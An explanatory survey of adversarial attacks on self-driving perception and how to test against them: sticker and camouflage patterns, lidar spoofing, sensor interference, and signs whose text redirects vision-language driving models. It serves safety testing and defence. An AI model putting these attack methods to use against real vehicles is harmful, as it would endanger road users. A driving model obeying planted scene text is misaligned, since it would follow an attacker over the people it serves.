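# Adversarial robustness testing and acceptance criteria for autonomous-vehicle perception

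## How a self-driving vehicle perceives, and what an adversarial input is

A self-driving vehicle senses the road with cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). It interprets most of the readings with neural networks, programs that engineers train on examples instead of writing rule by rule. These networks are accurate on ordinary scenes but can fail badly on adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool them, such as a stop sign with a particular pattern of stickers. Adversarial robustness testing means making such inputs under controlled conditions and measuring their effects on the detector and the vehicle. Manufacturers and regulators have to decide how much testing is enough and what results are good enough for the road.

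How much a perception error matters depends heavily on who is driving. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of attacks on driving AI by Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), explains the six levels of automation, from 0 to 5, defined by the engineering society SAE. Level 2, which includes Tesla's Autopilot, is driver assistance. The system steers, accelerates and brakes while a human watches and must be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 3, drivers may look away but must respond when the system prompts them. At Level 4, the level of robotaxis, nobody in the vehicle has to take over. If a Level 2 car misses a stop sign, an attentive driver can still brake, but in a driverless car only the rest of the system can make up for the error.

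A Level 4 system drives only within its operational design domain, or ODD. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), using SAE's wording, defines this as the operating conditions the system was designed for, including limits on weather, place, time of day and type of road. ASAM, a standards association in the car industry, gives the examples of a slow shuttle on fixed urban routes among pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway system for four-lane divided roads in dry conditions only. Guidance from the University of York treats the ODD as a set of commitments that the vehicle will drive safely inside it, detect when the conditions no longer hold, and then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. An adversarial sticker on a sign does not change the weather or the vehicle's location, so a monitor that checks those conditions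 would not trigger the fallback.

### One stop sign, from light to brakes

Suppose a vehicle is 30 metres from a junction with a stop sign. Its camera focuses light onto a grid of cells, each recording a brightness for red, green and blue, so the image is a large table of numbers. The sign fills a patch perhaps a few dozen pixels wide. The patch contains the sign's colour and lettering but not its distance, which software has to infer.

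The lidar measures distance directly. It fires a laser pulse and times the echo:

distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

The formula divides by two because the light travels out and back. An echo from the sign arrives after about 200 nanoseconds. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) used the Velodyne VLP-16 lidar in their experiments for *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. It records echoes for about 667 nanoseconds, which by the same formula corresponds to 100 metres. Every echo becomes a point with three coordinates and an intensity, and the points together form a "point cloud". The cloud can be sparse. The VLP-16 has 16 lasers spaced 2 degrees apart vertically, so at 30 metres its rows of points lie about a metre apart, and a sign 75 centimetres across catches at most one row, which is a handful of points. Lidars with more lasers capture more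 points.

The next step is detection. A camera detector is a neural network that takes in the image and returns a list of objects, each with a bounding box, a class and a confidence score (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026, *SoK*). For the sign, the output might be a rectangle, the label "stop sign" and the number 0.94. The software drops detections whose score falls below a set value. A lidar detector does much the same in three dimensions. Cao and colleagues studied a version of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, that used a map to remove points outside the road, then sorted the remaining points within 60 metres into a 512 by 512 grid. A network gave each cell a probability of belonging to an obstacle, and the software grouped cells above 0.5 into objects and drew boxes around them.

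Sensor fusion combines the readings into one estimate of the scene. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software pairs a lidar box with a camera box when the two overlap enough. The usual measure of overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. In early fusion, the software merges the raw or lightly processed data first, and a single network detects objects in the result. With either method, a second sensor plausibly makes the system harder to fool about a parked lorry, but it gives less protection for a stop sign. Lidar can confirm that a flat object stands at the roadside (if the map filter has not already discarded it), but the system relies on the camera to recognise the red paint and the word STOP.

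A tracker then links detections across frames and estimates how each object moves. It can keep tracking an object through a few frames in which the detector misses it. A prediction module extrapolates the paths of other road users, a planner computes a trajectory that stops at the line, and a controller applies the brakes. Whether the car stops in time depends on its speed and its distance from the object at the first reliable detection.

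Each module relies on the output of the one before, so an early error can reach the brakes or die out along the way. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which examined 121 papers on sensor attacks, stresses that a successful attack on one component does not guarantee harm at the vehicle level, because the error has to survive fusion and every later stage. Researchers therefore separate model-level success, where the detector errs on a frame, from system-level success, where the whole vehicle does the wrong thing.

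Not every vehicle has this layout. Tesla uses cameras without lidar or radar. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, describe an industry trend towards end-to-end designs, in which one trained network maps images more or less directly to driving actions. As recently as 2022, Shen and colleagues described such designs as demonstrations only. Zhang and colleagues exclude them from their analysis, and much of the published evidence concerns modular designs.

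### What makes an input adversarial

The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes an adversarial example as a modified sample that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. NIST calls using one against a finished model an evasion attack. Cao and colleagues give the usual mathematical form, in which M is the model, x the original input and y its correct label. In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for an altered input x′ such that M(x′) ≠ y, so if y is "stop sign", any other label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker looks for M(x′) = y′, where y′ is a label chosen in advance, such as "speed limit". Among the valid inputs that work, the attacker typically wants the one closest to x.

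Fooling a perception system is harder on a road than in a computer file, where an attacker can set any pixel to any value. On a road, the change has to be something a printer, projector or laser can produce, and it has to keep working as the car approaches. It can be visible, since drivers are used to seeing stickers and graffiti on signs. The useful definition for vehicles is therefore broader than the laboratory one. An adversarial input is an object, pattern or signal that somebody makes on purpose to cause a perception error.

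Fog, a scratched lens, a faded sign and a failing sensor can all cause the same errors as an adversarial input, but they are not adversarial because nobody chose them. NIST makes the same distinction and does not cover flaws that cause failures without an adversary. The same mud on a sign is an attack if someone smeared it there to hide the sign, but wear and weather if a passing lorry threw it there. An attack does not need clever optimisation. Khan and colleagues include ordinary objects, such as cardboard and traffic cones, that an attacker places where they will confuse a detector.

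The distinction matters to a tester because engineers can drive for a year, count the foggy hours and estimate how often the detector fails in them. Malicious stickers have no comparable natural rate. How often they appear depends on whether anyone wants to make one and how hard it is to find a pattern that works.

### Rare by chance, easy on purpose

Adversarial inputs can be very easy to find even where random testing turns up almost none. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained small networks to tell pairs of German traffic signs apart, with a median accuracy of 98.5% on test images. They then searched for a small change to each image that would change the network's answer, using the network's gradient, which shows how to adjust each pixel to increase the error. They found one for 77% of the test images.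 They also tried 2,000 random changes on each of those images, up to twice the size of the smallest successful attack. The answer changed at least once for only 0.36% of the images. That share rose to 5.1% with random changes up to five times the size of the attack, and to 36% at ten times.

The reason is geometric. Treat an image with n numbers as a point in n-dimensional space, and suppose that a flat boundary between "stop sign" and "other sign" passes at distance ε from it. An attacker who knows the direction of the boundary needs a step of length ε. A tester who draws random points from a ball of radius δ around the image crosses the boundary with probability

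P ≤ ½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

With two dimensions and δ = 2ε, roughly one random draw in five crosses the boundary. For the traffic-sign images, which have 30 × 30 × 3 = 2,700 numbers, the bound on the probability of crossing is about 10⁻¹⁶⁹. Nearly all directions in a high-dimensional space run almost parallel to the boundary, so a random step barely moves towards it. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that, for a linear classifier, the random noise needed to cross the boundary is larger than the smallest deliberately chosen change by a factor of about the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 52 for these images. An attacker who can choose changes only within a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change only about ten times the minimum.

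At δ = 10ε, the formula allows about one image in 800 to flip after 2,000 draws, but Sutton and colleagues measured more than one in three. Presumably the networks' decision boundaries curve, or the search did not always find the nearest crossing. The images are also tiny, and a network that sorts cropped signs into two classes is very different from a detector on a moving car. But the gap between 77% and 0.36% is large enough to remain meaningful despite much of this uncertainty, so passing a random-noise test is very weak evidence that a network can withstand an attacker.

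Adversarial search can also cover ordinary driving conditions instead of pixels. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested trained driving agents in a simulator that randomly varied the shape of the track and counted hitting a wall as failure. Random testing needed a median of about 1,000 runs to find a crash, while a search guided by a second network needed about 5. The second network had learned which tracks were hard from earlier, weaker versions of the agent. Random testing took 2.7 hours, and the guided search took roughly a minute, plus five minutes to train the second network. Every track came from the normal range, so the same crashes could have occurred without the guided search.

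### What an attacker knows, reaches and wants

The gradient search on traffic signs was a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has full knowledge of the network, including its parameters. In the black-box setting, the attacker does not know the parameters and can at most observe outputs, perhaps by submitting images and reading the labels or scores, which NIST calls query access. Many papers add a grey-box setting for partial knowledge. A black-box attacker can also build an attack against their own model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it works on the target too.

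Two-thirds of the attacks that Shen and colleagues collected were white-box, and only 9% were black-box. Four years later, Khan and colleagues found that black-box attacks were still largely confined to cameras, while work on lidar and radar mostly assumed inside knowledge. Cao and colleagues argue that white-box attacks are still realistic because an attacker could reverse-engineer the software. White-box attacks are also useful for testing, because the manufacturer already has the parameters and a test that uses them comes closer to the worst case than one that does not.

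Attackers differ in what they can access as well as in what they know. An attacker can change an object's surface, shape or position. They can alter the light by projecting an image onto a sign or shining a laser into a camera. They can also interfere with the signal an active sensor depends on. The main example is lidar spoofing, in which the attacker sends laser light into the lidar so that it reports false points or misses real ones. An attacker who breaks into the vehicle's computer has other options, but those fall under conventional cybersecurity and require different tests.

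Most work on attacking detectors covers two goals. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, such as a stop sign, so the car drives through the junction. An appearing attack makes the detector report an object that is not there. This can also be dangerous. Cao and colleagues showed in simulation that a phantom obstacle can make a moving car brake hard, risking a rear-end collision, or leave it stuck at a junction after the light has changed. An attack that makes the detector label a stop sign as a speed limit sign combines the two, because it hides the real sign and reports a false one. Raising the confidence score required for a detection makes phantoms harder to create but real objects easier to hide, so a tester who measures only one type of attack can mistake a changed threshold for an improvement.

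### Passing a test and being safe enough

A pass threshold is the measured value that a component or vehicle must reach in a given test. For example, a detector might have to find the stop sign in 95% of frames between 40 and 10 metres, with any of 200 sticker patterns on it. An acceptance criterion is the level of remaining risk at which someone judges the whole system safe enough to deploy. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, a company that decides one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving should not deploy a car that fails more often than 10⁻⁸ times per mile. The criterion can also be in words. The UN rules of June 2026 oblige manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

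A car might be too dangerous to deploy even if its detector passes the sticker test, and a failure may matter less if the car's map already records the stop sign. To turn a 95% detection rate into a risk per mile, an engineer would need to know how often a missed sign leads to a collision, how well the 200 patterns represent what an attacker would try, and how often anyone tries. Tests can help estimate the first two, but test driving can't measure the number of attempts because that depends on people outside the vehicle.

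## Making test inputs for cameras

Testers compute sticker patterns like the 200 in that imaginary test instead of collecting photographs of real graffiti, because random changes rarely fool a network. Most published methods for cameras follow the same steps. The tester picks a network to attack and writes a loss function, whose value falls as the attack improves. A computer then adjusts the pattern to lower the loss across many simulated views, using only colours that a printer can produce. The tester prints the pattern, films it and counts the frames in which it worked at each range of distances.

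### Writing the objective

A manufacturer can attack its own detector directly, but an outside laboratory usually can't. The laboratory instead attacks a similar network, called a surrogate, and relies on the attack transferring to the manufacturer's detector.

The loss that the optimiser minimises depends on whether the attack is meant to hide a sign or make one appear. YOLOv5, a widely used camera detector, proposes 25,200 candidate boxes for an image of 640 by 640 pixels. Each box has a probability P that it contains any object and a probability V for each class of object. For a hiding attack, *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (FTE; Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022) averages 1/(1 − P) over the most confident boxes on the sign. That term is 10 when P is 0.9, 2 when P is 0.5 and about 1.1 when P is 0.1, so the boxes with the highest P have the most influence on the optimisation. For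 an appearing attack, FTE uses 1/(P × V), where V is the probability of the sign that the detector is meant to report. This loss is low only when both P and V are high.

A pattern optimised on a single photograph tends to stop working when the camera moves. *Expectation over transformation*, the usual remedy, optimises the average result over many altered views. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced it and used it to make 3D-printed objects that a standard classifier mislabelled from a variety of angles. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, adapted the idea to road signs and named their method Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. With M for the model and y′ for the label the attacker wants, their objective is:

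δ* = argmin over δ of { E[ J( M(x + t(m·δ)), y′ ) ] + λ‖m·δ‖ + NPS(δ) }

- δ is the pattern, and δ* is the best one the search finds.
- m is a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that confines the pattern to the sign, or to sticker-shaped areas on it.
- x is an image of the sign, drawn at random from a collection that covers different distances, angles and lighting.
- t moves the pattern with the sign. If the sign in x is rotated, t rotates the pattern by the same amount.
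- J measures how far the model's output is from y′. For a hiding attack on a detector, a hiding loss like the one above takes its place.
- E is the expectation, meaning the average over all the sampled images.
- ‖m·δ‖ is the size of the change, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises a conspicuous pattern.
- NPS is a non-printability score, which rises when the pattern uses colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

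The computer can't average over every possible view, so at each step it draws a small batch (Jia and colleagues used 16) and follows the average gradient. The result depends on which views are in the collection it draws from. Eykholt and colleagues mixed real photographs of signs with synthetic changes because they expected synthetic changes alone to miss some physical effects. Jia and colleagues added blur to imitate a shaking camera and lowered the resolution to imitate distance.

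Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing* (SIB), noticed that a detector recognises a stop sign more readily when the sign stands on a pole beside a road, which makes it harder to hide. They therefore optimised their attacks against realistic street scenes found with an image search engine.

Because the objective is an average, a pattern can get a high score by working very well at 10 metres even if it hardly works at 30. A tester who cares about a particular stretch of road has to sample it heavily during optimisation and report the results for it separately.

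### Ink, paper and light

Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can show. For each colour in the pattern, the non-printability score multiplies together the distances to every colour on a list of printable colours, then adds up these products. A colour on the list adds nothing to the score because one of its distances is zero. Zhao and colleagues used a simpler rule and capped the saturation of every pixel, since printers reproduce muted colours more faithfully.

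Cameras distort colours, as printers do. *TRAP* (2026), which describes attacks on a robot-control model, accounts for both distortions at once. The researchers printed a board of reference colours, photographed it, and trained a small network to predict how each on-screen colour would look to the camera. Many methods also penalise differences between neighbouring pixels (total variation), because fine detail is lost in printing and at a distance.

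Simulation is not a reliable substitute for testing with printed patches. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) compared printed patches with digital imitations of them. The printed colours were less saturated, and how well a patch worked depended strongly on its position in the scene. In the same positions, the imitations performed much like the original digital patches, but the printed patches performed differently.

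Printed samples can also be too small to show whether simulated results hold in physical tests. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) studies decals seen from almost directly above and models printing with measured ranges of ink colour. The decals succeeded 12.1% of the time in simulation, while the physical trials showed only that the real rate was at most about 13.3%. These results are compatible, but the study concludes that its physical sample was too small to detect any gap between the simulated and real rates.

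### Stickers and posters on signs

RP2 came with a test protocol that later work largely followed. Eykholt and colleagues photographed each altered stop sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away. They then drove towards each sign at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame of the video. A misread altered sign counted as a success only if the network read a clean sign correctly from the same place. Without that control, a tester can credit the stickers with errors the network would have made anyway.

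Their best-known stickers, a few black and white rectangles, made the classifier output "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 photographs and in 84.8% of the sampled video frames. Some margins were narrow. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, the network's confidence was 0.37 for the speed limit and 0.31 for the stop sign. More importantly, the network was a classifier, not a detector, and the researchers cropped each image to the sign by hand. When they cropped at random instead, keeping most of the sign in view, the network output "Speed Limit 45" only about 70% of the time, though it was still wrong 90% of the time.

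A detector has to locate the sign in the image. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that signs made with RP2 failed against two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. It suggests that this is because a detector cannot place its box precisely, so the pattern reaches the network at varying sizes and offsets. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) later described an improved RP2 that made YOLOv2 miss a stop sign in over 85% of the frames of a laboratory video.

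Zhao and colleagues tested their signs outdoors and reported results in distance bands of 5 metres. To hide a stop sign, they altered the detector's internal features as well as its final output, so that even early in processing the sign looked less like a sign. For appearing attacks, they used a poster with one pattern nested inside another. The whole poster works from far away, and only the centre works from close up, where the camera sees it in more detail.

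The hiding attack succeeded in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres but in 70% at 10 to 15 metres, because the detector finds a nearby sign more easily. The appearing attack, by contrast, worked best at short range and head-on. On a cloudy day it succeeded in over 98% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Zhao and colleagues cite a braking distance of about 20 metres for a car at 60 km/h on a dry road, so a car at that speed that first detects a stop sign at 12 metres can't stop in time. A success rate averaged over the whole approach combines frames in which the car could still stop in time with frames in which it is too late.

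For FTE, Jia and colleagues filmed more than 100,000 frames by day and by night at up to 30 metres. They attacked a speed limit sign, using YOLOv5 as the surrogate. While driving at 20 to 30 km/h on a sunny day, they hid the sign in 96% of 824 frames. An appearing attack worked in 60% of 630 frames. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so the frame counts overstate the number of independent trials.

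Their results also depended on details that a tester could easily overlook, such as the height of the sign. One pattern was meant to make a 40 speed-limit sign be recognised as 60. At 25 to 30 metres, it worked in 3% of frames when the sign was 1.5 metres above the ground and in 57% when it was at 5.5 metres. At distances under 10 metres, the greater height reduced the pattern's success rate by 45%.

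Transfer to other detectors varied just as much. Jia and colleagues tested the patterns they had made for YOLOv5 on four other detectors. The hiding attack succeeded in 71% to 98% of frames, but the attack that made detectors read a 40 sign as 60 succeeded in only 59%, 46%, 2% and 0%. Presumably there are more ways to make a detector miss a sign than to make it mistake the sign for a particular other one. All of these detectors were trained on the same set of sign images, which may have inflated the transfer rates. But the hiding pattern also stopped a 2021 production car from displaying the correct limit.

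### Vehicles in camouflage

Many newer driving systems merge the images from cameras all around the car into a single overhead map of the surroundings and detect objects on that map, rather than examining each image separately. A sticker on one door of another vehicle may be invisible to most of the cameras, so researchers have turned to patterns that cover the whole vehicle.

Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, optimised a camouflage pattern for an Audi against BEVFormer-base, a bird's-eye-view detector. They used 2,500 scenes from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and rendered each scene with and without the car. The loss measured how much the car changed the detector's internal map, so lowering it made the map look as if the car were absent. They had to restrict this comparison to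 the area around the car, which takes up about 3% of the map, because the pattern had almost no effect otherwise.

The researchers measured detection in simulation by average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the detector finds more objects and lower when it makes false reports. Then they printed the pattern, wrapped a full-size car in it and photographed the car with a six-camera rig.

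| Detector | Precision in simulation, normal paint | Precision in simulation, camouflage | Detections lost on the real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base (attacked directly) | 0.618 | 0.191 | 49.6% |
| BEVFormer-small | 0.721 | 0.285 | 47.0% |
| BEVFormer-tiny | 0.514 | 0.381 | not reported |
| BEVFormer-base-seg-det | 0.750 | 0.329 | not reported |
| BEVFormer-small-seg-det | 0.634 | 0.331 | not reported |
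| BEVDet-R50 | not reported | not reported | 64.4% |
| BEVDet-R50-CBGS | not reported | not reported | 42.1% |

In simulation, the detector Lyu and colleagues attacked directly lost 69% of its precision. The four they had not attacked lost 26% to 60%, so some of the effect was lost in transfer. On the real car there was no clear loss, but with 150 images for each paint scheme, the margin of error on each percentage is at least about 8 points, too wide to separate 49.6% from 47.0%.

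The same team also wrapped the car in a printed version of an older camouflage, designed against ordinary single-camera detectors. In simulation it lowered BEVFormer-base's precision only from 0.618 to 0.567, but on the real car it removed 30% of that detector's detections. Perhaps any strange wrapping confuses the detector, or the photographs differed in lighting and position. The experiment didn't include a car in a meaningless pattern, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The new method's margin over the older camouflage, between 7 and 22 points depending on the detector, is a more cautious estimate of what it adds.

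Average scores can also hide failures at particular distances and viewing directions. Lyu and colleagues split a simulated test by distance and direction, with 40 scenes for each combination. From one direction, BEVFormer-base scored 0.001 at 40 metres, an almost total failure, and 0.641 at 15 metres, slightly above its overall score for a normally painted car. They don't report normal-paint scores for each combination, so the detector's own weakness at that range could explain part of the failure at 40 metres. The simulator also needs checking, because the original BEVFormer-base scored only 0.309 on normally painted simulated cars, and Lyu and colleagues had to retrain it on 500 simulated scenes to reach 0.618.

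A plain grey patch is a simple control that shows how much of a patch's effect comes from covering part of an object. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) included one in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. They optimised a patch against two detectors together, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, adjusting the weight of each during training, then tested it on a third, SSD. On a standard set of everyday photographs, SSD's mean precision was 56.9% with grey patches and 32.1% with the adversarial ones. The best rival patch, which its makers had optimised on YOLOv5 alone, left SSD at 37.5%, so optimising against two detectors helped somewhat. These results are digital. Zhu and colleagues also printed their patches and photographed them outdoors, but they published only example pictures of those tests and no success rates.

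Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, attacked several bird's-eye-view detectors, but only in the CARLA simulator. They scaled each patch to the target's size in the image and centred it on the target. This is convenient for comparing detectors, but it doesn't guarantee that a printed patch would have the same effect.

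*Off the Rails* (2026) attacked end-to-end planners by rendering patches into recorded drives. On one representative drive, the planner that held up best, which had been trained on deliberately altered images, lost 10.2% of its score. The patches mainly caused frontal collisions and never sent a car off the road or the wrong way. The planner trained on altered images was still highly vulnerable to digital changes across the image, so a good result against patches is weak evidence of robustness to other attacks.

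### Patterns on the road surface

A pattern on the asphalt can target the lane detector. This network outputs lines instead of boxes, so the loss has to reward a shift in the line, and the natural measure is how far the car would drift sideways. Shen and colleagues list lane departure and the collisions it could cause among the possible effects of such attacks.

Road markings can also create phantom objects. Street artists paint stretched pictures that look solid from one spot, a technique called anamorphosis. *PHANTOM* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) used it to make a flat image of a car look three-dimensional to an approaching camera. The geometry depends on the camera's height and distance from the picture, so the illusion works only over a short stretch of road. Shuvo and Hossain searched over the distance and the object's apparent width and height, scoring each candidate with YOLOv2 as the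 surrogate.

Unlike a sticker, a picture that resembles a real car tests whether the system can tell a flat image from a solid obstacle. A person standing in the right place might be fooled as well.

Shuvo and Hossain tested the picture in the CARLA simulator against four detectors other than YOLOv2, taking 25 measurements in each 1-metre band of distance. They scored the attack on each detector as a fraction of the highest possible success between 3 and 9 metres. It scored 0.71 against Faster R-CNN, about 0.53 against SSD and YOLOv5, and 0.27 against RetinaNet. There is no figure for YOLOv2, so the loss under transfer is unknown. Rain lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.56. In many bands the attack succeeded every time, but 25 successes out of 25 are compatible with a true rate of 89%. Shuvo and Hossain did not test the picture on a real road, where wear, dirt and uneven asphalt would distort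 it.

### Interference with the camera signal

An attacker can also disturb the camera's electronics with radio-frequency signals, without changing the scene. The effect depends on the sensor. According to *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025), earlier work controlled individual pixels in CCD sensors well enough to insert a false white car. CMOS sensors, the other main type, are also vulnerable.

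Liao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, studied a cruder effect, in which the interference makes the camera lose rows of the image on their way to the processor. The software then misreads the colours of other rows, which leaves coloured strips across the picture. A tester can imitate this by swapping colour values in chosen rows. The tester has no pattern to optimise and just varies the number of strips from a few to many.

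To check the imitation, Liao and colleagues took 300 images that other researchers had made with real interference and recreated the same strips digitally. Across a range of detectors, the drop in precision did not differ significantly between the real and simulated sets. This result is encouraging but doesn't show that the two are equivalent, especially since each detector contributes only one value to the comparison.

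Liao and colleagues then applied the strips to 10,000 driving photographs. In clear weather, the detector A-YOLOM scored 0.796 without strips, 0.696 with 1 to 6 of them, 0.474 with 7 to 12, and 0.291 with 13 to 20. Its score for marking out the drivable road fell much less, from 0.914 to 0.791. They did not test the attack on a moving car, so these figures measure the damage from a given number of strips but not how often an attacker could produce them in traffic.

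### Signs that give instructions

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. Such a model might describe the scene, reason about it and then choose a manoeuvre. It can also read text in the scene, so words in front of the camera can act as instructions. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that the attacker therefore needs no access to the system's text input.

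A sign's wording alone is often not enough to mislead a driving system. In *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), DriveLM, a driving system run with GPT-4o, approached pedestrians on a crossing. It correctly decided to stop despite a sign reading "Proceed", but drove on when the same word appeared in different colours. *CHAI* therefore searches over the sign's wording and appearance together. As in expectation over transformation, one sign has to work across many images of a scene, but this black-box attack tries out words, fonts and colours instead of following a gradient through pixels.

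The signs succeeded in up to 81.8% of cases against DriveLM in simulation and in at least 87% of cases in the best trials with a physical robotic vehicle. On models and images not used in the search, they succeeded over 70% of the time on average. Tests on a robotic vehicle are better evidence than tests on edited photographs, but they don't show how well the signs would work against a production car at road speed.

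A fair test also needs genuine signs, because a model could pass a test containing only false signs by ignoring all text, and would then drive into a closed road. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), an unprotected model with six camera views turned right because of an advertisement. The same model ignored a real "Road Closed" sign when told to drive forward.

Testers also have to vary the conditions for attacks that place written instructions in an image. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) measures how font size, rotation, blur and contrast affect these attacks, and compares them with the same kind of instructions typed as text. Typed instructions were about five times as effective as images against GPT-4o and about twice as effective against Claude, but roughly equal against Qwen3-VL and Mistral. Results from an ordinary chat test therefore can't replace a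 camera test.

*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes scene text that makes a model reason for longer without necessarily changing its answer, so testers need to record response time as well as the chosen action.

These models are also vulnerable to ordinary patches, but the evidence is less direct. *PhysPatch* (2025) uses 1,000 images from driving scenes but attacks general-purpose models rather than models trained to drive. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) attacks driving models and lets their actions affect their next camera input. It tests two scenarios in CARLA, a pedestrian crossing and motorway steering.

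## Testing lidar and sensor fusion

A printed pattern that fools a camera has little effect on a lidar, which measures distance instead of colour. To fool a lidar, an attacker can send laser light into it or put a misleading object in its path. Laser attacks have progressed from laboratory demonstrations over a few metres to tests on a car travelling at 60 km/h. Newer lidars have features that stop some of these attacks, although manufacturers added them for a different reason.

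### How false light becomes a false point

After firing a pulse, a lidar waits briefly for the echo. In *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026) point out that a conventional lidar cannot tell a real echo from any other light that arrives during this window. Lidars generally keep the strongest return, so a bright false pulse replaces the real echo, and the false pulse's arrival time sets the measured distance. Delaying the false pulse by one nanosecond makes the point appear 15 centimetres farther away.

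An appearing attack therefore depends on timing. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) traces the idea to experiments that relayed the lidar's own pulses back to it. Relayed light arrives late, so the false points can't be closer than the attacker's device. To put a phantom car just in front of the victim, the attacker has to predict when the lidar will fire next and in which direction. This prediction, called synchronisation, requires detailed knowledge of the lidar's scanning pattern.

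An attacker can also use synchronisation to hide an object. Many lidars discard readings at very short range because these are unreliable. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes how false pulses can move an object's points so close to the sensor that it discards them. The method works because the lidar's firing sequence is constant and often published in the manufacturer's datasheet.

An attacker can flood the receiver without any such prediction by sending pulses faster than the lidar fires, so that at least one lands in every receive window. The points that belonged to a pedestrian end up at random distances, and the detector receives scattered points instead of the pedestrian's shape. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) introduced this attack and named it high-frequency removal. An older version, which used a continuous beam, had hidden only a metal plate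 about 40 centimetres across, for less than four seconds.

All of these attacks require the attacker to keep light on the sensor, but for different lengths of time. A phantom that lasts a few frames may be enough to make a car brake hard, while a hiding attack has to succeed in frame after frame because the tracker retains an object through short gaps in detection. Zhang and colleagues describe how a hiding attack could end in a collision, which requires the spoofing to be nearly continuous and the system to rely mainly on lidar. They also list an attack that slows the lidar detector, so a tester should record processing time as well as missed objects.

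### The first-generation results

Until 2023, nearly all the evidence came from one sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16. Cao and colleagues used about 60 false points in 2019, and the 2020 study used about 200, while a real car just ahead produces around 2,000. The attackers therefore searched for small patterns that a particular neural network would mistake for a car, so these experiments tested weaknesses in the detector as much as in the lidar.

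Sato and colleagues used better optics and electronics to inject more than 6,000 points across 80 degrees of the VLP-16's view. That is enough to imitate a complete car, so the attacker no longer needs to exploit a flaw in the network. The attack also undermines defences that look for cars with suspiciously few points.

They also measured how accurately the false points landed. Within a frame, each point was off by about 10 centimetres, and the whole shape jumped by about 35 centimetres from one frame to the next. The most recent previous model of these errors was based on intuition and assumed much larger ones, so simulations understated how effective the attacks would be. Testing a detector with simulated spoofing therefore requires measured errors, just as camera testing requires measured ink colours.

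Most of these results don't carry over to other lidars. The researchers measured injection on seven sensors and could draw a shape of their choosing only on the VLP-16. Its successor, the VLP-32c, fires two lasers at once, and a false pulse reaches both receivers, so the false points come in pairs at equal distances. The five newer sensors were harder to control because they vary their pulses.

### Random timing and pulse fingerprints

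Manufacturers began to vary the pulses so that lidars on neighbouring cars would not pick up each other's light. One method, timing randomisation, changes the interval between pulses unpredictably, over a range of about 0.3 microseconds in the Livox Horizon. An attacker who guesses the firing time can be wrong by that much, which by the range formula puts a false point up to 45 metres from where the attacker intended, spreading the points of the phantom car along the laser beams.

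Sato and colleagues simulated the effect on 15 scenes with a phantom car up to 14 metres ahead. Without randomisation, five detectors trained on the same data reported the phantom in 80% to 100% of cases. With randomisation at the levels measured on five real lidars, each detector's average fell to between 16% and 34%.

The training data made an even larger difference. Under the same randomisation, one detector design reported the phantom in 10% of cases when trained on the data used in Baidu Apollo, 16% with data from Waymo, 90% with data from Lyft, and 100% with nuScenes, another public collection. The versions trained on Lyft and nuScenes would report a car from as few as 10 points. This made them easy to fool with phantoms but made real cars harder to hide from them, and the ranking was roughly reversed in the removal tests. A spoofing result for a lidar therefore means little unless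 the tester also names the detector and its training data.

Pulse fingerprinting is the other protection. The Hesai XT32 appears to send two pulses for each measurement, vary the gap between them, and accept only pairs with the right gap. Random false pulses sometimes match by chance, so the researchers could still plant about 100 points. Most detectors recognise a car from 100 scattered points, so fingerprinting lowered the success of appearing attacks by only 3% on average. It worked much better against hiding attacks, because losing 100 points leaves most of a real car's points in place.

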